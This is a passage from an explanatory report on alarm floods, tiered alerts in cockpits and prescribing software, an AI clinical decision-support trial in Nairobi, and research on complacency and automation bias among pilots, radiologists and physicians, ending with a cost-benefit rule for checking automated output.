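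In the terms used earlier for a single output, the record supplies the reason and the expected result, but not the confidence. The method leaves confidence out because it aims for alarms that are always worth answering. The operator must believe that every alarm is valid and requires a response (Chemical Engineering Progress, 2017). That aim is reasonable for a level gauge, but hospitals can't achieve it with a sepsis score when most of its alarms are false. For such a tool, the confirmation entry is probably the most valuable part of the record, since the students in Manzey's chemical plant experiments largely stopped ignoring alarms once they could check them.

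A second difference is that a high level in a drum has a few known causes, which engineers can list once. A risk score may combine dozens of measurements, and the ones that raised it differ from patient to patient. Software therefore has to produce that part of the explanation for each alert, and nobody reviews it before the nurse reads it.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

The usual target is an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes, with no more than ten in any ten minutes. The IChemE Safety Centre rates an average above two per ten minutes, or a peak above 20, as poor. About 80 percent of alarms should be low priority, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high. An operator should spend less than 1 percent of the time in an alarm flood. Even this limit allows about seven hours of flooding a month, and Milford Haven's worst flood lasted minutes.

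Averages can hide the problem, because operators have little need for alarms while a plant runs steadily. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* cites a survey of 37 operator consoles that averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation, only slightly too many. It also reports that at 95 percent of the consoles in one survey, the average monthly peak was between 31 and 50.

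The same article describes two experiments that tested the recommended rates. In the first, students at Louisiana State University ran a simulated pipeline. They handled alarms equally fast at one, two, five and ten per ten minutes, but more slowly at 20. In the second, working refinery operators and pipeline controllers faced between 15 and 30 alarms per ten minutes for an hour. They took about 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and nearly 26 at the highest. Thirty alarms in ten minutes leave only 20 seconds for each, so a queue built up. The professionals used the alarm priorities as intended, keeping up with high- and medium-priority alarms by spending less time on low-priority ones.

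These results suggest that the official limits are cautious, but the participants had nothing to do except answer alarms. The number of alarms an operator can handle also depends on how much thinking each one requires. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering contrasts an alarm for a stopped pump, which the operator simply restarts, with one for a high tank level, which may take so much diagnosis that an operator can handle only a few in an hour. A sepsis alert is much more like the tank alarm.

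### Whether fewer alarms improve performance

It's hard to show that removing alarms makes plants safer. Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* describes a trial in which 11 working operators from a Canadian ethylene plant each dealt with four simulated compressor failures. In each one, the operator had to find a valve that stayed open although the display showed it as closed. Operators faced about 250 alarms in two of the scenarios and about five in the other two, where software reduced the number by taking the state of the plant into account.

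Operators reported a much lower workload with five alarms, and some called the change a "no brainer." But the plant burned off about the same amount of gas either way. That total covered the period from the first alarm until the operator found the faulty valve, so finding the valve much sooner should have reduced it. By contrast, automating the shutdown steps, which cut the operator's actions from about 120 to eight, reduced both workload and the amount of gas burned.

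The trial may understate the benefit of fewer alarms, because the researchers told operators beforehand that a second valve would fail. In a real alarm flood, operators may never think to look for another fault. At Milford Haven, nobody had warned the operators that a valve was not in the position shown on the display.

An earlier nuclear experiment also found that alarm design had little effect on performance. In *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance*, O'Hara, Brown and colleagues (2000) had six two-person crews work through 16 simulated disturbances with different alarm displays and degrees of alarm reduction. All the crews handled the disturbances effectively, and there were few significant differences between the designs. The researchers thought the alarm systems were generally good and that crews made up for differences between them by getting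 information elsewhere. Six crews is also too few to reliably detect anything but a large effect.

A laboratory study gives some support for removing alarms at the source. Stanton, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, varied how quickly alarms appeared and what share of them mattered. Speed affected how well people detected the important alarms, but whether these made up 2, 6 or 10 percent of the total did not. The cry-wolf experiments tested whether people would bother to respond to an alarm, whereas here they only had to find it, so the results don't conflict. Stanton concluded that engineers should put more effort into defining alarms well than into blocking those that have already gone off.

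There is good evidence that rationalising alarms reduces workload. The argument that it also prevents accidents rests mostly on alarm floods such as the one at Milford Haven. Those floods are still a fairly strong reason to do it, since no operator can read an alarm every 2.4 seconds, let alone an explanation of each.

### Alert levels in the cockpit

Aircraft designers also rank alerts by the response they need. Under US certification rules, a warning requires pilots to notice and respond immediately. A caution requires them to notice immediately but respond later, and an advisory requires them to be aware of it and may require a later response. Warnings are red and cautions are amber or yellow. An engine fire produces a warning, while the loss of one of several hydraulic systems typically produces a caution.

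Many airliners hold back even some true alerts during take-off. Once an aircraft is moving fast, braking to a stop can be more dangerous than taking off with a minor fault, and a sudden light or chime might prompt a pilot to brake. These aircraft therefore suppress most cautions from about 80 knots until they have climbed to a set height, typically 400 feet on Boeings and 1,500 feet on Airbuses, when pilots can use the information. A hospital alert that fires after staff have started treatment comes too late to be useful and still interrupts them.

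These levels help less when one fault sets off several alerts at once. Such simultaneous alerts contributed to the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, which killed 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 157. Both planes had a system called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. If the pilots countered this with their trim switches and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

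On both flights the sensor on the captain's side was reading far too high. This triggered MCAS and the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Other alerts indicated that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The Lion Air crew countered MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes before they lost control.

The pilots had too many alerts, and none of them identified the bad sensor. Boeing had intended every MAX to have an alert for disagreement between the two sensors, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not bought. One accurate message about the sensor would probably have helped the crew more than all the alerts about its effects. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air crew had no description of the system that was pushing the nose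 down.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a September 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, examined how Boeing had judged this risk. Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted tail movement, act immediately to relieve the forces on the controls, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric trim. It therefore classed the failure as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". US regulatory guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions.

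Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but it reproduced only the tail's movement and not the sensor failure behind it. The test pilots could see the trim wheel turning and feel the nose dropping, but they had no stick shaker and no airspeed or altitude alerts. The NTSB found that neither the simulator tests nor the written assessment had considered how the combined alerts might affect which procedure pilots chose. On the two accident flights, and on an earlier Lion Air flight that landed safely with the same fault, the pilots' responses varied and did not match Boeing's assumptions.

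The NTSB made seven recommendations to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It said the FAA should require manufacturers that assume pilots will respond correctly to consider every alert that might accompany a failure. The FAA should also develop better ways to test such assumptions, and set standards for diagnostic tools that direct pilots to the most urgent action when several alerts appear together. In the NTSB's view, pilots in an emergency most need to know what to do first. A full technical explanation of the sensor failure could wait until they had control of the aircraft.

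The second crash suggests that better information alone may not have been enough. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a flight manual change that described the effects of a bad sensor and told pilots to switch off the electric trim and leave it off. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling hard on the controls. Flight data suggest that the electric trim was back on shortly before the crash, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again. The crew had an instruction the Lion Air pilots lacked, but they had very little time to carry it out and were under heavy physical strain.

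In 2020 Congress passed a law that, after two years, would bar the FAA from certifying new airliners unless their alerting systems distinguish warnings, cautions and advisories and help crews prioritise their actions. Congress later exempted the 737 MAX versions still awaiting certification, on condition that Boeing made other safety changes to the fleet, including a way to silence false stall warnings from the stick shaker.

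### Tiered drug alerts

Hospitals have copied alert levels most directly in prescribing software, where doctors override many or most warnings. In a tiered system, only the most dangerous drug combinations block an order. Less serious ones bring up a warning that the doctor can override, and minor ones bring up an on-screen note that doesn't interrupt the doctor.

*Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two teaching hospitals that used the same list of drug interactions. One sorted the alerts into three tiers by severity, and the other showed them all as the same interrupting warning. Across 71,350 alerts, prescribers accepted 29 percent at the tiered hospital and 10 percent at the other.

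Prescribers at the tiered hospital accepted all of the most severe alerts, compared with 34 percent at the other hospital, but the tiered system did not let them override these alerts. The middle tier is a better test because prescribers at both hospitals could override those warnings. They accepted 29 percent with tiers and 10 percent without. This is what we'd expect if removing trivial warnings makes prescribers take the rest more seriously, but the researchers did not assign them to the two systems at random, and the hospitals may have differed in other ways.

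Shah and colleagues (2006) had earlier tried a similar approach in outpatient clinics, described in *Improving Acceptance of Computerized Prescribing Alerts in Ambulatory Care*. They chose a limited set of alerts and let only the more serious ones interrupt clinicians. Of 18,115 alerts, 71 percent did not interrupt, and clinicians accepted 67 percent of those that did. The study had no comparison group, and acceptance doesn't prove that the advice was right for the patient.

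A randomised trial showed the danger of making the top tier too strict. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom et al., 2010) describes a trial that assigned 1,981 clinicians either to usual practice or to an alert that was very hard to override. The alert appeared when they ordered warfarin, a blood thinner, and an antibiotic that can cause dangerous bleeding when taken with it. Clinicians dropped the order after 57 percent of the new alerts, compared with 13.5 percent under usual practice. But the alert also delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs at once, a harm that acceptance rates don't measure, and the researchers ended the trial early.

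### AI Consult in Nairobi

Language models can comment on almost any part of a consultation, so they can produce far more warnings than software that only checks for drug interactions. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied one attempt to limit these warnings at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship.

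Penda's first version gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60 percent of visits and often did not act on correct advice. The second version, AI Consult, ran in the background on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each time a clinician finished an important part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the prescriptions, the software checked the record so far and returned a colour, a reason and an action to consider:

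- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical concern and appears as a pop-up that the clinician must read and acknowledge before continuing.

The clinician can still leave the decision unchanged after a red alert. This avoids the problem in the warfarin trial, but it also lets the clinician click past a good warning.

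The design took a lot of adjustment. Early versions gave too many red alerts for missing details of the patient's history. These alerts were often reasonable, but acting on them all would have changed Penda's way of working too much, so the team relaxed the threshold while keeping red alerts for missing vital signs. In another early version, acknowledging one red alert triggered a new check of notes that the clinician had not finished, which could produce a cycle of pop-ups. The green tick was a late addition. Without it, clinicians waited in case a warning was still on its way, because they could not tell whether the check had found no problems or was still running.

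The timing of the check also mattered. Penda first considered running it when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. The team moved the check earlier, but heavy use slowed the software, and engineers had to rework it to answer in under three seconds on average.

Between January and April 2025, Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. The study covered 39,849 visits. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found that clinicians with the tool made 32 percent fewer errors in history-taking, 10 percent fewer in ordering tests, 16 percent fewer in diagnosis and 13 percent fewer in treatment. The tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error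 in about one in 14.

The colours alone did not achieve this. In the first month, clinicians with the tool corrected only slightly more of the serious problems than clinicians without it. For the clinicians without it, the software recorded red alerts but did not display them. Penda then had respected colleagues explain the tool, coached clinicians individually, and told each one how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. Unresolved alerts fell substantially, and the tool's effect on errors grew.

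This measure does not separate clinicians who rightly reject a red alert from those who ignore it. Penda had reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good, so more compliance was probably an improvement here. With a less accurate tool, the same pressure could teach clinicians to accept bad advice.

The interruptions were also frequent. At the start of the study, 45 percent of visits by clinicians with the tool produced an initial red result, and this fell to 35 percent by the end. Even at the lower rate, a typical clinician would have about 50 such visits a month, while nurses using COMPOSER in San Diego received fewer than two alerts a month. Korom and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes before the software flagged them. Clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid a pop-up.

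The same doubt applies to the error rates, because the physicians judged only written records. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes will improve their ratings even if the care stays the same. Fuller notes could explain much of the large improvement in history-taking, but they are less likely to explain changes such as fewer inappropriate prescriptions. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study, selected the physicians who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis.

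The study did not show that patients recovered better. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39 percent of patients answered the calls, and most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so even a real benefit would be hard to detect from the calls. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. PATH, a global health non-profit, has since begun a separate randomised trial of patient outcomes at Penda's clinics.

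## Why reliable automation leads people to stop checking

Once a hospital has cut its false alarms, staff may rely too much on the alerts that remain. Ship's officers can also rely too much on automation, as they did on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, in June 1995, about 17 miles off course. The cable to the ship's GPS antenna had come loose soon after it left Bermuda. The receiver began estimating the position from speed and heading, without accounting for wind and current, and the autopilot steered by those estimates for about 34 hours. The only signs were a brief, quiet alarm and the letters "DR", for dead reckoning, in small type on the receiver. The officers plotted the ship's position every hour using the same receiver, although a separate radio navigation system on the bridge could have shown them the error. None of the roughly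 1,500 people on board was hurt. The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on the automated equipment first in its explanation of the accident.

### How attention moves to other work

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain such lapses by where people direct their attention. In their account, overseers come to trust automation that works well. Most overseers also have other tasks, many of which will visibly go wrong if neglected, while the automated task seems to need little attention. They therefore pay less attention to the automated task, which is often reasonable.

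Overseers can't easily tell when they are checking too little. If the automation is right, the result is the same whether or not anyone checked it, and the time saved goes into other work. Each uneventful hour seems to confirm that less checking was fine, so overseers check even less, a pattern psychologists call learned carelessness.

When the automation finally fails, overseers may miss the failure because they don't look at the relevant display, or because they look without taking in what it shows, as drivers sometimes do when they glance down a road and pull out in front of a motorcycle. They trust the automation less and resume some of their checking only if they notice the failure.

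Parasuraman and Manzey think this also explains much of automation bias. Someone who follows wrong advice may have given too little attention to contrary evidence, even when it was on the screen. They therefore treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same shift in attention. This makes it harder to tell the two apart by asking whether the overseer had the contrary evidence.

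### Steady and changing reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. They ran two experiments with 40 people in all, using a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main experiment, participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel while software monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions and corrected them. Participants were supposed to notice any malfunction the software missed and step in. They did this for four 30-minute sessions.

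For some participants, the software caught a constant share of malfunctions, either about 88 percent or about 56 percent. For others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose software had constant reliability caught roughly a third of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about four-fifths among those whose software kept changing.

Some of the people with steady reliability had software that missed nearly half of all malfunctions, so good performance can't be the whole explanation, and steadiness seems to matter too. When software got worse, people probably noticed the failures and went back to checking the gauges. If it was poor all along, someone who had stopped checking would not see how poor it was.

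In the second experiment, watching the gauges was the only task. Participants caught the failures very efficiently, and equally so whether reliability was steady or changed. This strongly supports the attentional account, because trust in the software alone should have led people to miss failures in both experiments.

Even the better software failed far more often than an airliner's systems do. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore ran a version in which the software failed only once per session, and many participants who had other tasks to do missed the failure. Rare failures are harder to notice because the overseer has had no recent reminder that they happen.

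### Pilots and students with imperfect aids

*Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) looked for the same problem among professionals. Twenty-five airline pilots, all used to highly automated aircraft, flew a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed without warning. For example, it might not load a new altitude correctly, which the pilots could see on their displays. On average, they missed a little over half of these failures.

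The simulator also gave a false engine fire message while the other engine indications were normal. Every pilot who received the message shut down the engine, although they had earlier said that such a message alone would not be enough to make them do so. Afterwards, many remembered seeing other signs of fire, although there had been none.

The fire result is less clear evidence of bias than it looks, because airlines train pilots to take fire warnings very seriously and an unnecessary shutdown is usually much less dangerous than an engine fire. The false memories are more worrying, because a pilot who sincerely reports having checked the other instruments may not have done so. The same could be true of a doctor who signs a statement that they independently reviewed the software's advice.

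In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simplified flying task with gauges to watch. Half of the students also had an automated aid that alerted them when a gauge needed a response. The researchers told these students that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect. The aid gave no alert for six of the problems. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97 percent of those problems, while students with it responded correctly to only 59 percent.

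On another six occasions, the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, and students followed it 65 percent of the time. They made these commission errors even though they knew which source to believe.

### Workload, experience, accountability and training

In the 1993 experiments, complacency disappeared when people had no other tasks. But radiologists and doctors also follow wrong advice when they have only one case to consider, so other tasks can't be the only cause. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, suggest that the effort of checking matters too. Comparing a gauge with its limit takes a second, but checking a diagnosis may mean making it again from the beginning. Overseers then gain less from the automation if they check it, which gives them more reason to skip the check.

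Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency among both novices and experts, and concluded that practice alone did not remove it. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested air traffic controllers with an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid failed to predict a conflict, controllers were less likely to notice it than when they had no aid, and those who missed it had looked at the radar less.

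Medical training offers some protection. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study led by Orson Xu in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI tool that explained its reasoning about skin conditions. The tool's wrong answers were much less persuasive to people with clinical training, but still had some effect.

That protection may also fade if doctors get less practice without the tool. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis, cites a study of colonoscopy before and after AI became routine. Before AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of procedures. Once it was routine, they found them in 22.4 percent of the procedures they did without it. Bainbridge's argument about unused skills would lead us to expect this drop, but a before-and-after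 comparison can't rule out other changes over the same period.

Results on accountability vary with what people have to account for. In the cockpit study, telling some pilots that they would have to justify their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt personally accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but perhaps careful pilots feel more accountable. In a later experiment, *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) assigned students to different kinds of accountability. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors than those who expected to answer for other parts of the task or for nothing.

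Hospital managers could easily pressure nurses to agree with the software by mainly asking them why they overrode alerts. Managers would also need to ask about bad advice that staff accepted, which is harder to find in the records.

Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, found that pairs of students were as likely as individuals to miss what the automation missed (omission errors) and to follow it when it was wrong (commission errors). Each student in a pair may have assumed that the other was checking. The same study found that teaching people about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. People who have been warned about bad advice can check it when it appears, but it's much harder to stay suspicious when no alert has appeared.

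#### Letting trainees see the automation fail

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tried a more direct kind of training in *Misuse of automated decision aids*. They taught 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. They told all the students that the aid could be wrong, but only half saw it give wrong diagnoses during training.

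The experiment recorded which system readings each student opened before accepting a diagnosis, and compared them with those needed to verify it. Students who had seen the aid fail checked significantly more of the necessary readings, but most students in both groups still checked less than full verification required. Near the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis after a run of correct ones. A minority of students followed it, mostly those who had been checking least. The training did not clearly protect students from this error.

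A related experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) suggests that the lesson is fairly narrow. Seeing the aid fail to report faults made trainees more alert to such failures but did little to make them check its diagnoses. A hospital that wants nurses to catch both missed sepsis and false alerts would probably have to show them examples of both.

Training with failures fits the attentional account well, since it gives people feedback they rarely get from reliable automation. But trainees who see too many failures may come to distrust a good tool, and the effect of a few hours of training may fade over months of uneventful use. Repeating the exercise during ordinary work might help, as airport security does when it inserts images of fake weapons into baggage scans. Inserting deliberately wrong advice about real patients would need great care to make sure that nobody acted on it.

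### Doctors given wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. There was no working AI, so the researchers could choose which suggestions would be wrong. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and the radiologist then chose a category. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct. The other 40 mammograms came in random order, and 12 of them had wrong suggestions.

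| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the suggestion was right, but the most experienced did much better than the others when it was wrong. Even they chose the correct category less than half the time, and that figure is rough because the group had only five people. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that made the image look more suspicious than it was.

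By these figures, inexperienced radiologists would have rated about 62 percent of the 40 mammograms correctly. The fake AI rated about 70 percent correctly, so the radiologists who were supposed to catch its errors would have done better by copying it. The very experienced group would have rated about 71 percent correctly, almost the same as the AI.

Radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the table compares right advice with wrong advice and has no comparison without advice. Some of the 12 mammograms might have been hard to rate anyway. A wrong BI-RADS category does not necessarily mean a missed cancer. Neighbouring categories can be hard to tell apart, and some disagreements between them have little effect on the patient.

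In an eye-tracking study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI failed to mark a cancer. They also looked at these cancers less often and for shorter periods. This is close to what the attentional account predicts, and it is a serious problem for a policy that relies on the radiologist having the whole image available.

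Language models give longer and more fluent advice than a BI-RADS category. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested how doctors respond when that advice is wrong. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that included training in critically evaluating AI output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

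Three other physicians, who did not know which group each participant was in, graded the diagnoses, the supporting evidence and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on average and the group whose advice contained errors scored 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors did no harm in the three unaltered cases, the loss in the altered ones was about twice as large. Participants did not have to use the advice, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent in both groups did.

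The trial shows that the course did not make these physicians immune to bad advice, but not whether it helped, since they had all taken it. The trial also had no group of physicians working without ChatGPT, so the altered advice may have misled the physicians who received it or merely failed to give them the help that the other group got.

A second trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi et al., 2026), gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases, this time with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations again contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, produced by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. They could use the rating to decide which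 recommendations to check more closely, which may be more useful to a busy doctor than a general warning. The rating would help much less if the models that produced it tended to make the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

#### Feedback that doctors did not use

The doctors in these earlier experiments received no feedback on how their patients fared. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether such feedback would help doctors recognize a bad AI system. They recruited a total of 223 physicians for two experiments through an online survey platform. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each an experimental drug. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. Immediately after each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had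 recovered.

In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it, whether or not they were labelled highly sensitive. Physicians nevertheless treated 89 percent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56 percent of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50.

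The physicians had enough evidence to recognize that the labels were misleading. On average, each treated about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 "low sensitivity" ones, and the two groups recovered at about the same rate. Judging how well the drug worked was harder because it required a comparison with untreated patients, and the average physician left only about three highly sensitive patients untreated. By trusting the label, physicians reduced the evidence they could have used to correct it.

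In the second experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. The 118 physicians still gave it to 78 percent of the high-sensitivity patients and 37 percent of the low-sensitivity patients, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second. The average physician had left about 19 low-sensitivity patients untreated and seen most of them recover.

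Vinas and colleagues expected physicians who liked AI, or thought this system was reliable, to follow the labels more closely, but they found no such effect in their first experiment. In an earlier study, they found similar results among internet users when the labels were not described as coming from AI. The problem may therefore be that people defer to any official-looking classification.

The physicians also had some excuse for deferring to the labels, since they knew nothing else about the disease and doctors usually have good reason to trust an established classification over their own experience with 60 patients. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge this and advise caution in applying their findings to real decisions. But deferring to the labels when choosing a treatment doesn't explain why the physicians misjudged the treatment results afterwards. That misjudgment suggests that giving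 doctors data on patient outcomes won't be enough unless someone also sets out the comparison that would reveal an error.

### From simulated errors to real patients

Researchers plant many errors in the advice because they would otherwise need a huge number of cases to see any. This lets them show that wrong advice makes trained doctors less accurate than right advice does. But a hospital can't predict from these results alone how many patients will be harmed, because that also depends on how often the real tool is wrong.

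Inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were about 60 percentage points less accurate when the advice was wrong. With 30 percent of suggestions wrong, that is about 18 additional wrong ratings per 100 mammograms. If only 3 percent were wrong and the effect stayed the same, there would be about two. But the effect might well be larger, because people who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one. So an experiment with many errors can overstate the total harm while understating how badly people handle each error.

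Other differences make doctors look worse in experiments than they would be at work. They have no real patient to examine, no colleague to ask and little to lose by being wrong. The planted errors may also differ from those that real software makes. Doctors can easily reject an absurd recommendation but have little chance of catching the errors of a tool that fails mostly on difficult cases.

Some evidence comes from ordinary care. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent of cases led to unnecessary treatment with heart rhythm or anti-clotting drugs. Clinicians caught the error in most cases, unlike most of the radiologists in the mammography experiment,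 but anti-clotting drugs can cause serious bleeding.

The best evidence on screening is more encouraging. Sánchez describes the MASAI trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists using AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44 percent less reading to do. If they had been missing many cancers because the AI had not marked them, more cancers should have been diagnosed between screening rounds. That rate was slightly lower with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women versus 1.76, although the difference could be due to chance.

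This is consistent with the mammography experiment. Radiologists in the Swedish programme could have followed some wrong suggestions and still found more cancers overall, because the AI drew their attention to other cancers. Sánchez classes the evidence that reliance on AI harms performance as a signal from single studies or limited designs, which can't establish how large or lasting the harm is. That seems right for the size of the effect, but its direction is better supported, since studies of cockpits, process simulations and several kinds of medical work have found similar results.

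Doctors also reject good advice. Sánchez cites a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic cases, those without it scored 74 percent, and the model alone scored 92 percent. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study of mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations and rejected about one in six of the correct ones.

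### Whether complacency explains anything

In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) doubt that complacency is a useful idea, because it gives a familiar name to a failure without explaining it. An investigator finds that a crew missed a fault, concludes that they were complacent, and then cites complacency as the reason they missed it. This explanation can't be disproved, because the missed fault is the only evidence for it. Dekker and Hollnagel would rather investigators describe what people were looking at and doing.

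The officers of the *Royal Majesty* checked the ship's position every hour, but against a GPS receiver that shared the fault. Plotting more often from the same receiver would not have helped, so it is misleading to call the officers complacent, which suggests that they should have tried harder. They needed an independent check and a more noticeable warning that the GPS signal had gone.

Moray and Inagaki (2000) make a different objection in *Attention and complacency*. They argue that a missed fault doesn't prove complacency, because an overseer with several displays can't watch them all at once. Even one who divides attention as well as possible will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears. To show complacency, a researcher would have to work out how often the overseer should have looked and then find that he or she looked less often. On this view, the low detection rates in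 the 1993 experiment don't establish complacency, because the participants may have been right to give more attention to flying.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied to the first kind of criticism in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*, arguing that researchers can measure such states separately from the errors they are supposed to explain, and can make falsifiable predictions. The attentional account makes such predictions. It would have been weakened if people had monitored just as badly with no other task to do, or if controllers who missed a conflict had looked at the radar as much as those who noticed it.

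The reply works well against the charge that complacency is only a label applied afterwards, at least in experiments that record where people look or what they open. It is weaker for accident reports, which often have no such record. It also doesn't fully answer Moray and Inagaki. Bahner and colleagues measured checking directly, but they compared it with everything needed to verify each diagnosis, and a sensible operator with a reliable aid might check less than that. Whether those students checked too little depends on how often the aid was wrong, how serious an error would have been and what else they could have done with the time.

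## When checking an automated step is worth its cost

How much an overseer should check depends on how often the automation is wrong, how likely a check is to catch the error, how much harm the error would do and what the check costs. A simple rule combines these. A check pays for itself when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance of an error, d the chance that the check catches it, L the loss avoided by catching it and c the cost of checking. The left-hand side is the average saving from one check.

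Suppose software writes the medicine lists in a hospital's letters to family doctors. An uncaught error takes up 500 minutes of staff time on average, in phone calls, corrections and extra appointments. A nurse can check a letter in 2 minutes and catches 70 percent of errors. If 1 letter in 1,000 is wrong, a check saves 0.001 × 0.7 × 500 = 0.35 minutes on average, which is less than the 2 minutes it takes. If 1 letter in 100 is wrong, the average saving rises to 3.5 minutes, and checking is worthwhile. The check breaks even at an error rate of about 1 in 175.

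This calculation leaves out the checker's own mistakes. If the nurse also wrongly changes 1 in 50 of the accurate letters, and each mistake adds 100 minutes of work, checking adds about 4 minutes per letter instead of 2. Checking then takes more time than it saves, even when 1 letter in 100 is wrong.

### Deaths, unknown error rates and skill

A check that might prevent a death isn't always worth doing, because nurses also need that time to keep other patients alive. A hospital therefore has to decide, at least roughly, how much staff time it would use to prevent one death. Suppose it chooses 5 million minutes, which is $5 million at a dollar a minute. If every uncaught error killed someone, a two-minute check would be worth doing even at an error rate of 1 in 1.7 million.

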